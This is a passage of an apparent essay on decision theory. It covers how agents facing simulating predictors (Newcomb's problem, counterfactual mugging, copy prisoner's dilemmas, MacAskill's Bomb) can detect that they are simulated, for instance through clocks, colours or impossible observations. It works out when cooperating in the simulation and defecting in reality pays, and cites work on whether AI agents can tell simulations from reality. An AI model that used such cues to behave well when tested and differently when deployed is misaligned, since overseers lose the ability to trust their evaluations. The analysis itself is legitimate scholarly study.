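The updateless agent now cooperates in the simulation and defects in reality. The opponent cooperates because the simulated copy did, so the agent gets 5 instead of 3 and the opponent gets the worst payoff in the game.

But this opponent follows a fixed rule, and an opponent that could reason would anticipate the betrayal. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider two AI agents that both understand the situation. Before the agents play a prisoner's dilemma, a device simulates the whole game once and shows both of them the result. The simulated agents are shown no simulation, so an agent that has seen one knows that its game is real. Its move then can't affect the other agent's, and it does better by defecting whatever the simulation showed, even if it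 had planned to follow a rule such as "cooperate if the other player cooperated in the simulation". Kovarik and colleagues conclude that mutual defection in the real game is the only equilibrium outcome, meaning the only outcome from which neither player could do better by changing its strategy alone. They compare the set-up to a dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts.

With the payoffs above, each agent gets 1. So if the other player knows that an agent can recognise a simulation, and can respond, that agent can end up with less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. It can get 5 only against an opponent that keeps copying regardless.

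### Whether an irrelevant memory can serve as a sign

A copy might also differ from the real agent only in details that seem to have nothing to do with the game. Two commenters in a forum discussion of UDT disagreed about whether such details matter. The first, a critic of UDT, had described a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by running a particular UDT agent, memories included, on the same game and copying its move. The program makes the same move against every opponent. If the UDT agent inside cooperates, a CDT agent playing the program can defect and get 5, in the payoffs used above, while a real UDT agent that cooperates gets only 3. The critic took this as a case in which CDT does better even though nothing in the world reads the agent's mind.

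The second commenter replied that UDT can assign different acts to different states of knowledge. Unless the program contains the real agent's exact memories, the agent can tell from the supposedly irrelevant details whether it is actually playing or running inside the program. It can then cooperate inside the program and defect outside it, as the CDT agent's success would suggest.

The critic objected that the same reasoning would make two UDT agents defect against each other if one were painted red and the other blue. The red agent would plan to cooperate if blue and defect if red, the blue agent would plan the reverse, and both would defect. The second commenter replied that two agents that reason alike will recognise that they do, and that each, before learning its colour, should consider itself equally likely to be red or blue.

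The payoffs give an updateless agent no reason to treat the colours differently. If both agents follow the map "blue cooperates, red defects", one gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that gives each colour a probability of one half therefore expects 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets if both colours cooperate. But if the predictor's copy is always blue and the real agent is always red, the map gives 5 to the only agent with anything at stake, so the colour distinguishes the two, as the clock does. A detail is useful to an agent that knows which version of it goes with the copy and which with the real agent. The commenters also noticed that an agent allowed to read the program could look up the colour of the agent inside and compare it with its own.

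The critic conceded the point and suggested that a predictor could give the simulated agent random irrelevant experiences. The agent could then no longer tell from the colour it sees whether it is simulated, because the program might randomly pick the same colour that the real agent sees.

A difference in code can have the same effect as a difference in memory. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the predictor simulates an agent running timeless decision theory and fills the opaque box according to that agent's choice, whoever the real decider is. A decider that follows another theory knows it isn't the simulated agent, so if the simulated agent takes one box, it can take both and get $1,001,000. One commenter thought that a decider running timeless decision theory could also do this, because its situation differed slightly from the copy's. Another replied that the simulated agent faced the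 same problem and would make the same choice, so the opaque box would be empty. The reply is right if the real agent and the copy receive identical inputs, but the first commenter is right if the agent can find a difference and knows what it means.

### When the copy notices only some of the time

The copy might miss a less reliable sign. Let q be the recognition rate, the probability that the copy notices that it is simulated, and suppose that the real agent never sees the sign. An agent that sees the sign then knows it is the copy. An agent that doesn't see the sign might be real or might be a copy that missed it, so its policy has to treat both cases the same way.

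What to do on seeing the sign is easy. The agent should cooperate, which here also covers taking one box and paying the $100 in counterfactual mugging, because only the copy is affected and cooperating improves the forecast. What to do on seeing nothing depends on three quantities:

- *a* is what the agent gets if it cooperates after a favourable forecast.
- *c* is what the real agent saves by defecting after a favourable forecast.
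- *G* is how much better off a defector is after a favourable forecast than after an unfavourable one.

If the agent cooperates on seeing nothing, its copy cooperates whether or not it notices the sign, and the agent gets a. If the agent defects on seeing nothing, its copy cooperates only when it does notice, so the forecast is favourable with probability q. The agent then expects

a + c − (1 − q) × G

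Defecting in reality pays when this is more than a, which means when c is greater than (1 − q) × G. Rearranged, the condition is

q > 1 − c/G

| Problem | c | G | Defecting pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | $10,000 | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copying opponent | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

In counterfactual mugging, the agent saves the $100 if the coin lands tails and gets the $10,000 if it lands heads. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so these probabilities cancel in the formula. In the dilemma, c is 5 − 3 = 2 and G is 5 − 1 = 4. The formula and thresholds are original illustrations for a predictor that runs one copy, and aren't results from the decision theory literature.

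In Newcomb's problem, an agent loses by trying to cheat the predictor even if its simulated copy recognises the simulation nine times out of ten. If the agent takes both boxes only when it sees no sign of being simulated, it expects $901,000, which is $99,000 less than it would get by always taking one box. The extra $1,000 from the clear box doesn't make up for even a small chance of a forecast that leaves the other box empty.

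The dilemma's threshold is low because of its payoffs, not the kind of game it is. Neal describes a dilemma between two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, each of whom has arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. Each can cancel the other's payment and take $1,000 for herself. If Sue ran a copy of Alice and made the same move as the copy, c would be $1,000, G would be $1,000,000, and the threshold would again be 0.999.

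An updateless agent's behaviour can therefore change abruptly as it gets better at recognising simulations. At q = 0.998, it always takes one box, and the predictor is never wrong. At q = 0.9995, it takes both boxes whenever it sees no sign of being simulated, and the predictor is wrong 99.95% of the time.

The change is more gradual in the dilemma if the agent can choose at random. Suppose it cooperates with probability p on seeing nothing, and the copy and the real agent randomise independently. In Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, the expected payoff rises or falls in a straight line with p, so the agent still does best at p = 0 or p = 1. In the dilemma, the expected payoff is

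1 + 4q + (3 − 5q) × p − (1 − q) × p²

The last term appears because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. At q = 0.5, the agent expects 3 if it always cooperates or always defects when it sees nothing, but 3.125 if it chooses by tossing a fair coin. It does best to defect sometimes when q is between 1/3 and 0.6, and every time when q is 0.6 or higher. Above the threshold of 0.5, always defecting when it sees nothing does better than always cooperating.

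Randomising can bring a small profit even when the agent has no sign that it is simulated. Neal considers a predictor that runs three copies of the agent and goes by the majority. If the copies and the real agent all randomise in the same way, the best policy is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. A single copy that takes both is outvoted, but a real agent that takes both keeps the extra $1,000. On average, this policy earns about eight cents more than always taking one box, and Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real agent and its copies are a single person who must make a single choice.

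Unlike the thresholds, causal decision theory requires the agent to estimate how likely it is to be real, and the theory's advice depends on how the agent makes that estimate. Cooper and colleagues describe two methods, using their predictor that tosses a coin and simulates the agent only on tails. "Halfing" keeps the probability of tails at 1/2, because the agent was going to face the problem either way, so the probability of being the copy is half of that, or 1/4. "Thirding" gives equal weight to each occasion on which the agent chooses. There is one after heads and two after tails, and the copy chooses on only one of the three, so the probability of being the copy is 1/3.

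The same two methods apply when the predictor always runs a copy that may miss the sign. An agent that sees no sign and uses thirding assigns probability (1 − q)/(2 − q) to being the copy. CDT then recommends taking both boxes when q exceeds 0.999, the same threshold as UDT's. An agent that uses halfing assigns probability (1 − q)/2, which lowers the threshold to about 0.998. Between these two thresholds, the halfer takes both boxes even though the policy of taking one has the higher expected value ex ante.

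### Whether the predictor still counts as accurate

A predictor whose simulation can be detected is arguably not the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The problem stipulates a predictor that is nearly always right, but the one in the four-policy table is wrong about every agent that cheats. This objection came up in another forum thread after someone suggested that the predictor could make the opaque box one colour in the simulation and another in reality. A commenter replied that some agents would take only the opaque box if it was red and both boxes if it was blue, so a predictor known to be always right couldn't change the colour. Someone also commented that anyone who outsmarts the predictor and leaves with $1,001,000 was not facing the real predictor.

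The objection is correct about the original problem, but stipulating that the predictor is accurate limits what the simulation may reveal. If the copy and the real agent observe different things, an agent can follow a policy of taking one box after the copy's observation and both boxes after the real agent's, and the predictor will be wrong about that agent. A predictor that is right about every possible agent must therefore show its copy exactly what the real agent will see. The stipulation requires a faithful copy in the standard problem, but a simulation that someone builds may not be faithful.

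The limit is less strict if the predictor may sometimes be wrong. Suppose it must forecast every agent correctly with probability at least R. If an agent cooperates when it sees the sign and defects otherwise, the forecast is right only when the copy misses the sign. This has probability 1 − q, so q can't be higher than 1 − R. A predictor that is 99% reliable about every agent must therefore use a simulation that its copies recognise at most 1% of the time. If the predictor has to be right only about updateless agents that want as much money as possible, recognition rates up to 0.999 don't make it less accurate in Newcomb's problem, because below that rate such agents have no reason to cheat.

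An agent will often know about the predictor's accuracy only from its record, which is weaker evidence than the stipulation. Suppose a predictor has faced 1,000 people in a room with a clock that shows whether they are being simulated. Of these, 500 took one box in both the simulation and reality, 495 took both boxes each time, and five noticed the clock and took one box in the simulation but both in reality. The predictor was right about 99.5% of them, even though anyone who looked at the clock could detect the simulation. The next person to notice the clock has no reason to expect the predictor to be as accurate about them.

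Neal makes a related point about prediction from traits. If a predictor is right 90% of the time, a participant may suspect that some unusual trait puts them among the other 10%. This is harder to believe when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time. But an agent with a plan that uses the clock has good reason to believe that it is an exception.

Such cases break Neal's condition, which requires that nothing participants know, including what they have decided so far, changes how likely they think the forecast is to match their choice. Neal shows that randomising can break it too. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart. It forecasts one box for the first group and two for the second, and is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the forecast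 was one box, so they know it will be right if they take one box and wrong if they take both. A real agent that has settled on cheating knows the same thing as soon as it sees that the clock is running.

Neal also requires participants to know the set-up, including that the predictor filled the boxes before they began to deliberate. If the copy is faithful, an agent can't tell whether it is the copy, so it doesn't know this. Neal accepts that someone could reject prediction by simulation for that reason. A distinguishing sign lets the real agent know that the boxes are already filled, but if the agent is prepared to use the sign, the forecast is no longer reliable. So if both conditions are read strictly, a predictor that simulates such an agent can't produce a genuine Newcomb problem with or without the sign.

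Kovarik and colleagues argue that a simulation can in principle be indistinguishable from reality for an AI agent, because the agent perceives its environment only through a stream of bits, which can be the same whether it comes from the real world or from a simulation. They also describe a case in which they are confident that this would work in practice. Two donors each send a trusted third party a program that decides how much to give to a charity. Each program receives a list of numbers from earlier simulated rounds and returns an amount. If the third party's computer is secure, neither program can find out whether its answer will move real money.

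Kovarik and colleagues expect it to become much harder to make a simulation indistinguishable from reality as the agent exchanges more information with the world. They suggest asking which agents a predictor could simulate without the agents being able to tell, and whether any of those agents is still capable enough for the task.

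## Inferring from impossible observations that one is simulated

A copy can find out that it's a copy if it sees something that could never happen to the real agent, even if its surroundings have no flaws such as a stopped clock. For example, a program that plays tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's last move. If someone starts the program and gives it a record of 100 rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated, no tit-for-tat player could have produced that record. A player able to check this would conclude that somebody had made the record up, and might suspect that the next round was made up too.

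Tit-for-tat is a fixed rule, so it's easy to tell which records are impossible for it. But for an agent that is still deciding, what can happen to it may depend on what it decides.

### The full box

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which *Problematic Problems for TDT* credits to Gary Drescher, the agent sees what the predictor has put in both boxes before it chooses. The predictor's rule needs careful wording, which *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) provides. Box A always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind when faced with two full boxes. Otherwise it leaves B empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the transparent version to raise the question of how an agent should use its observations to update its beliefs.

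If the predictor works by simulation, it has to show its copy two full boxes:

In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor runs a copy of the agent and shows it two full boxes. If the copy takes only one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B, and the real agent sees that B is full. Otherwise, the predictor leaves B empty, and the real agent sees that it is empty. An agent that knows this setup, and knows it would take both boxes if it saw B full, can therefore infer from seeing B full that it is the simulated copy.

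    # the real agent sees what the predictor did
    if agent(seen) == "take one":
        return box_b
    else:
        return box_b + 1000
```

The input to the second call now depends on the output of the first. Suppose an agent has always assumed that it would take both boxes, and knows that the predictor never errs. It sees two full boxes and reasons like this:

1. The predictor fills box B only for agents that would leave the $1,000.
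2. I would take both.
3. So the predictor has left, or will leave, the real box B empty.
4. This box B is full, so it isn't the real one, and I am the copy.

If the agent cares about the real agent's money, it takes only box B, because a copy that does so causes the predictor to fill the real box B. But then step 2 is false, because this agent does leave the $1,000 when it sees two full boxes. The predictor fills the real box, and the real agent sees it, goes through the same four steps, and wrongly concludes that it is the copy. It leaves the $1,000 to benefit a real agent it believes is somewhere else, and it collects $1,000,000 because of that false belief.

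An agent that notices this may start again from the corrected premise that it takes one box. It then infers that a full box can be real, so this one is real, and it loses nothing by taking both. That conclusion makes step 2 true again, so the agent can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

The inference "so this one is real" is mistaken. If the agent takes only box B on seeing two full boxes, then both the copy and the real agent see them, so the agent can't tell from seeing them which of the two it is. As in the ordinary problem, that uncertainty can give even a causal decision theorist a reason to take only box B. Here it does so if the agent thinks its chance of being the copy is more than about 1 in 1,001. But this way out of the circular reasoning isn't available if the predictor proves a theorem about the agent's program and never runs a copy.

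An agent that chooses a policy avoids this circular reasoning because it doesn't start from the observation that B is full. It considers its possible outputs for "B full" and "B empty" and works out what the program returns for each combination. If it would take one box on seeing B full, the real agent gets $1,000,000. If it would take both, the real agent finds B empty and gets $1,000 or nothing, depending on its output for "B empty". No policy returns $1,001,000. So the agent should leave the $1,000 when it sees two full boxes, and it can decide this without judging whether it is real.

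FDT reaches the same answer by treating observations differently from CDT. As Yudkowsky and Soares define the theories, a CDT agent that sees a full box updates its model of the world so that the box is full, and then compares acts. An FDT agent uses the observation only to identify which of its outputs it is setting, namely its output when it sees a full box. It can therefore see that B is full and still take into account that B would be empty if that output were "take both". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, 99 out of 100 agents inclined to take both boxes on seeing the money find B empty, though they admit they are tempted to think an agent could see the money and then defy the prediction.

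With a predictor like that, a full box is improbable but not impossible for an agent that would take both. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose that every agent takes both boxes when B is empty. Leaving the $1,000 on seeing B full then has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), and taking it has an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). At p = 0.99, the two values are $990,010 and $11,000. Leaving the $1,000 is the better policy even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance (p above about 0.50025).

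If the predictor is infallible, we can't ignore empty boxes just because the story says the box is full. If we did, it would follow that a real agent looking at the full box will leave the $1,000, and there would be no decision left to discuss. If the predictor is fallible, we can take the full box as given, as Schwarz does in concluding that the agent should take both. The policy view doesn't deny that taking both is the better act, but it adds that hardly anyone who would take both ever sees a full box.

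### Situations that a decision rules out

Nesov thinks that a decision problem can describe something that never happens. On his view, there is a definite answer to what an agent would do if it saw two full boxes, even if it never sees them, and that answer helps determine whether it does. The situation is possible if the agent would take one box and impossible if it would take both. An agent that is still deciding therefore doesn't yet know whether its situation is possible, and it has some influence over whether it is. Nesov calls a situation "impossible" if it doesn't actually happen, given the policy that the agent actually follows, and he stretches the word to cover outcomes of extremely low probability.

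A sceptic in the same forum discussion found this incoherent, arguing that anything that happens to you is real and therefore possible. Nesov replied that seeing something happen doesn't show that it happens. When people ask how someone would react to a green sky, the person in the question sees a green sky even though the actual sky is blue.

Nesov and the sceptic then argued about programs. Suppose a function f takes a description of an observation and returns 0 or 1, and nobody ever runs it on "green sky". The sceptic held that a function nobody calls returns nothing. Nesov held that f("green sky") might still be 0, rather than 1 or nothing, and that people can learn about it without running f. For instance, someone could prove that f("green sky") equals g("blue sky") without ever finding out either value.

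Nesov is right that a deterministic program has a settled answer to every observation, including those it never receives, and the transparent Newcomb problem depends on this. If the agent would take both boxes, the predictor's forecast is about a case that never occurs in reality, so there must be a fact about what the agent would do in that case. The sceptic's objection to the word "impossible" is stronger, since most people would say that a very improbable thing can happen. It's also less obvious that people have a settled answer to every observation. But if a predictor could forecast people reliably, that would be good evidence that they have settled answers to the observations its forecasts cover.

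In Nesov's view, an agent that sees a full box may be real or a copy, but its observation may also belong to a case that the predictor has only reasoned about. The agent can't check this by examining the box more closely, because the predictor may have reasoned about that too. It can still give the answer that it would want the predictor to find.

Nesov also mentions that an agent can exploit a predictor that imagines impossible situations. The predictor may imagine the agent seeing something that the agent knows can't happen. If the predictor doesn't know it's impossible, and doesn't notice that the agent knows, the agent can give whatever answer suits it and will never have to act on that answer in reality.

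### A digit of pi instead of a coin

An agent can know that some things are mathematically impossible. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks an agent for $100 after a coin lands tails. Nesov replaced the coin in a follow-up with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor announces that the digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

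To an agent that doesn't know the digit and can't compute it, this is no different from a coin toss. It gives even and odd a probability of one half each, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. An agent that can compute the digit can check what it hears. When a real coin has landed heads, the predictor's copy hears that it landed tails and can't detect the lie. But when the digit is odd and the copy hears that it's even, the copy can compute the digit and conclude that the real agent would never hear that.

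A participant in an early discussion of UDT argued that the agent should therefore compute the digit, then pay if the result is odd and refuse if it is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor's copy computes that it is odd and pays, and the real agent receives $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent computes that it is even and keeps its $100. The participant concluded that an agent that updates on its own calculation will "win both ways", and saw no reason for it not to update.

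Nesov replied that the predictor doesn't ask what the agent will do given the actual digit. It asks what the agent would do if the digit were even, and he described how a predictor might find out. Suppose the agent's program is this:

```
def agent(n):
    if is_odd(pi_digit(n)):
        return "pay"
    else:
        return "refuse"
```

The predictor replaces the test `is_odd(pi_digit(n))` in the agent's code with `False`. The altered program does not pay, so the predictor withholds the $10,000 even though the digit is odd. With this policy, the agent never loses or wins any money.

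| Policy | The copy computes the true digit | The predictor makes the copy compute "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever asked | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if own calculation gives an odd digit | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Each side is right about one column. The participant had in mind a predictor that runs the agent's code unaltered. Against that predictor, the calculation works exactly like a stopped clock, in that the copy can learn from it that it is a copy, and the agent gains $50 by using it. Nesov had in mind a predictor that tampers with both the calculation and the announcement. The phrase "if the digit were even" is compatible with either predictor.

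If someone offers an agent an ordinary bet at even odds that the digit is even, and lends it a calculator, the agent should use the calculator. Knowing the digit is a problem only when a payment depends on what the agent would have done if it had learned something different about the digit.

A commenter questioned Nesov's surgery, asking whether an agent should also pay if the predictor replaced the digit of pi with the number 0, and how anyone would compute what the agent would do if 0 were odd. The commenter decided such questions have no objective answer. What the predictor finds depends on where it makes the cut, and an agent that knew the predictor's method would want to rewrite its own code so that the cut gave the profitable result. Nesov thought the two cases differed in degree. All of a program's information about the 10,000th digit may come from a single procedure, which is easy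 to find and replace, but the fact that 1 is odd affects nearly everything the program does.

A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes a related complaint about an agent that checks the digit before it pays. If the digit is odd, the check would show that it is odd, so there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. If the agent doesn't check, the predictor can lie to it, and the problem is well defined. One could ask instead what the agent would do if its check had malfunctioned, but then the agent has to doubt its own arithmetic.

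Another suggestion in reply to Nesov was that the agent is uncertain mainly about its own source code, rather than about pi. If its calculation returns "even", that could be because the digit is even, or because the digit is odd and the predictor has altered the agent's code to return "even" regardless. An agent that can't rule out the alteration doesn't know the digit, however carefully it calculated, so it should pay. This gives the right answer against Nesov's predictor without requiring anyone to imagine a world where pi has a different value. It also means that the altered copy can't tell it is being simulated, because it never sees the contradiction.

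Nesov observed that the predictor could remove the contradiction more simply by picking the digit's position at random, so that this choice replaces the coin toss. Suppose it picks position 10,001, where the digit is 5. To find out what the agent would have done on an even digit, it asks its copy of the agent about position 10,000 instead. The copy correctly computes that digit as 8, so it sees nothing impossible.

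But if the position is fixed and the predictor tampers with the copy's arithmetic, it's unclear how far an agent should take updatelessness. Suppose an AI treats its uncertainty about digits of pi much like its uncertainty about coins, so it can bet on them. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, reflective consistency then seems to require a fixed prior over mathematical facts. (An agent is reflectively consistent if it never wishes that it followed a different decision rule.) The AI would have to keep paying even when it looked as obvious to it that the digit was even as that 2 + 2 = 4. Its prior would need to assign a non-negligible probability to a claim it can instantly refute, and there is no agreed account of what such a prior would look like.

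### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, UDT1.1 gets only $1,000. The agent computes the predictor's forecast, which in effect makes the boxes transparent to it.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions, one where the agent succeeds and one where it fails. The agent and the predictor both decide by searching for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger, and in it one can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. The agent looks first for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first act for which it finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none.

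In the successful version, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to some large maximum length. The agent can't complete the predictor's search, but it can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, and hence that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box. It finds no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor can prove that the agent will do this, so it has filled the box.

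The second version swaps the agent's axioms and limits with the predictor's. Now the predictor's search is the one that stops, and the agent can trace it to its result. If the predictor filled the box, the agent can prove that taking both leads to $1,001,000, which is first on its list, so it takes both. If the predictor left the box empty, the agent can prove that taking both leads to $1,000 and can't prove that anything leads to more, so it again takes both. The predictor can prove all this quickly, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

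So the agent never gets to exploit the discovery that the box is full. An agent that would take both boxes after computing "full" can never get that result, just as it could never see a full box in Drescher's problem. It loses the million because it treats the forecast as settled during the deliberation that the forecast was about.

A commenter pointed out that the second agent is arguably right to take both boxes. It can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no assurance that the forecast will match its choice. The commenter was still worried that the agent proves that taking one box leads to $0. This is true, since the box is empty, but the box is empty only because of how the agent responds to proofs like this one, so the agent shouldn't base its choice on the proof.

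In principle, the agent can avoid this problem by choosing a response to each possible forecast before using the forecast. It may already know the forecast, as long as it keeps that knowledge out of the decision. If it has chosen to take one box when the forecast is "one box", it can then apply that choice to the forecast it computed, which turns the problem into the transparent Newcomb problem. The predictor then needs to follow only the agent's choice of policy, which may be short enough for a weak predictor to understand.

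That last point leads some people to call the problem rigged. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem on the grounds that only the agent's choice matters, not how the agent reaches it. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* doubts that this defence works here too. The predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough, so two agents that both take one box may get different amounts because one reached its decision by a longer route. This difference is real, but it weakens the defence less if the agent can choose how much to compute before it commits itself, since taking a long route is then something it did.

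### The bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a case in which the same kind of reasoning that leads an agent to leave $1,000 in a transparent box gets the agent killed. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left has a live bomb in it, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100.

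A long-dead predictor simulated the agent. She put a bomb in the Left box if the simulated agent took Right, and put nothing in it if the simulated agent took Left. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another predictor.

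According to MacAskill, CDT and EDT recommend Right, and FDT recommends Left. FDT recommends Left because if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", it would have returned "Left" in the simulation too, so there would be no bomb and the agent would save $100. MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than any of the strange ones that people hold against CDT and EDT. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a decision-maker who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility.

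Defenders of FDT usually accept its recommendation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) stresses that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* applies its idea of cooperating with one's past self to a variant of the case.

Let D be the most money the agent would give to avoid burning to death. If the predictor's copy sees the bomb, always taking Left has an ex ante expected cost of D × 10⁻²⁴, and always taking Right costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy if D is less than 10²⁶ dollars. An agent that would give any sum, however large, to avoid burning to death should take Right under UDT.

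Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, defends Left on these terms. He thinks every decision problem should come with a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does over everything the construction can produce. The construction of Bomb almost never puts a bomb in front of an agent that would take Left. MacAskill objected to judging policies by the prior. He described someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Surely, he argued, the old expectation shouldn't make them choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever turns out to taste better, so UDT recommends hummus. In Bomb, unlike the sandwich case, the agent's response also affects what it's likely to observe.

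For anyone who saw the bomb, a false claim about the predictor's accuracy would be a more ordinary explanation than a failure with odds of one in a trillion trillion. This matters even to an agent that doesn't update. Suppose its prior gives one chance in a million to a fraudulent predictor who places the bomb by tossing a coin. A policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb then has a one-in-two-million chance of killing the agent, so it's worth following only if D is below about $200 million. This very small doubt lowers the limit on D from more than all the money in the world to an amount that many people would put on their lives.

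### Whether the observer could be the simulation

MacAskill's predictor simulates the agent, so the person looking at the bomb might be the simulated agent. Whether that helps depends on what the simulated agent sees in the left-hand box. The case doesn't specify this, and a reader of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* asked about it.

| Policy | Copy sees no bomb | Copy sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
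| Always take Left | Free, but fatal once in 10²⁴ times | Free, but fatal once in 10²⁴ times |
| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |
| Left if there is no bomb, Right if there is | Free, but $100 once in 10²⁴ times | $100, except when the predictor fails |

If the simulated copy sees no bomb, it takes Left, as anyone would. An agent that sees a bomb can then infer that it is the real agent and that the predictor has failed. The policy in the last row is the best of the three, and UDT agrees with MacAskill that anyone who sees a bomb should take Right. The objection applies only if the predictor also showed the copy the bomb and the note.

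In that case the observer's chance of being the copy depends on what the observer would do. An agent that would take Left sees a bomb every time it is the copy, but only once in 10²⁴ times when it is real. If it gives equal weight to each occasion, it should be almost certain that it is the copy. Taking Left then sets off a simulated bomb and saves the real agent $100. An agent that would take Right sees a bomb both when it is the copy and when it is real, so it has about an even chance of being real and would be foolish to risk its life for $100. Each disposition produces the probabilities that justify it, so an agent that doesn't yet know what it would do can't decide by estimating how likely it is to be simulated and has to compare the policies instead.

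The reply also assumes that the copy cares about the real agent. The reader who raised the question about the copy's view thought that a person might care only about what happens to this instance of themselves, and such a person would choose Right, as if certain to be real. UDT can't represent that attitude, because its utility function has no marker for "me". Another commenter replied that even this person would want to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes. That may be right, but someone who hasn't bound themselves can reasonably say that it's too late to do so.

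Suppose the observer knows it's real because of a sign that the copy lacked. The predictor's forecast then depended on what the agent does without the sign. The agent can take Left when the sign is absent, and when the sign is present, take Right if there's a bomb. UDT recommends this policy, which costs $100 once in 10²⁴ times. So if the observer really knows it's real, UDT gives the same answer as MacAskill, and the reply is unnecessary. If the copy had the same evidence, it was just as sure that it was real, and it was wrong, so an observer with that evidence is convinced that it's real but doesn't know it.

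The observer can't reply that it might be simulated if the predictor never ran a copy and instead forecast the choice by proving a theorem about what the agent does when it faces a real bomb. Some people suggest that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent would be conscious, so the observer might still be a model in the predictor's head, but this is hard to believe of a proof, which may be a few lines long. Here the observer can know that both it and the bomb are real, and UDT still recommends Left to any agent whose D is low enough. The remaining defense is that taking Left was an excellent gamble. A defender can compare the agent with a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational. But the gambler has already lost, whereas the person in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live.

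## How a belief in being simulated can mislead an agent

A person facing the bomb might make a simpler mistake and decide that she is probably the simulated copy, so it doesn't matter which box she takes. She may be right that she is probably the copy, but it doesn't follow that her choice doesn't matter. Anyone able to fake evidence of being in a simulation can rob an agent that reasons this way.

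### When nothing in the simulation has an effect

Imagine a simulation that nobody reads or acts on. An agent that cares only about real money can press one button for $50 or another for $20, and it thinks it is simulated with probability s. The simulated buttons do nothing, so the first is worth (1 − s) × $50 and the second (1 − s) × $20. At s = 0.999, these come to five cents and two cents. In general, for any two acts A and B,

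EU(A) − EU(B) = (1 − s) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where u is the utility of the act if the agent is real. Unless s is exactly 1, the factor (1 − s) is positive and can't change which act is better. The credence cancels out of the comparison, and the agent should choose as if it were real.

If s is exactly 1, every act is worth the same and the agent loses nothing by choosing at random. But s can be 1 only if the agent rules out any chance that it has misread the clock or misunderstood what the clock means. An agent that is merely very sure loses expected value by choosing at random.

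The cancellation assumes that s is the same whichever act the agent chooses, and that nothing the agent cares about happens inside the simulation. Suppose the agent has to walk across town to collect the $50, and the walk is tiring enough that it would pay $10 to avoid it. A simulated walk is just as tiring, so the walk is now worth taking only if (1 − s) × $50 is more than $10, which means s must be below 0.8.

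*How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* applies a similar point to altruism. If many simulated people are making the same choice as you, deciding to help others in the short run does good many times over. A small chance of being simulated could therefore make short-term help look much more valuable relative to work on the far future, which a short simulation never reaches. The paper's rough calculation still favors work on the far future by several orders of magnitude.

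### When a predictor uses the result

Simulated acts do have an effect if a predictor is waiting for the result. In Newcomb's problem, a copy that takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real one, whereas the real agent's choice affects only $1,000. For an agent that cares about the real agent's money, one-boxing has an expected causal gain of

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

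The expected gain from taking only one box rises with s, the probability that the agent is the simulation, and reaches $998,999 at s = 0.999. An agent that takes both boxes because it is "only" a simulation is therefore mistaken, since its choice matters a thousand times more if it is the simulation than if it is real.

The agent may doubt that its simulation has anything to do with a predictor. Let r be the probability that it does, given that the agent is simulated. The first term becomes s × r × $1,000,000. With s = 0.999, one-boxing is still better as long as r is above about one in a million. An agent nearly certain that it is simulated has almost nothing to lose by one-boxing, so even a remote chance that a predictor is using the simulation should be enough reason to do it.

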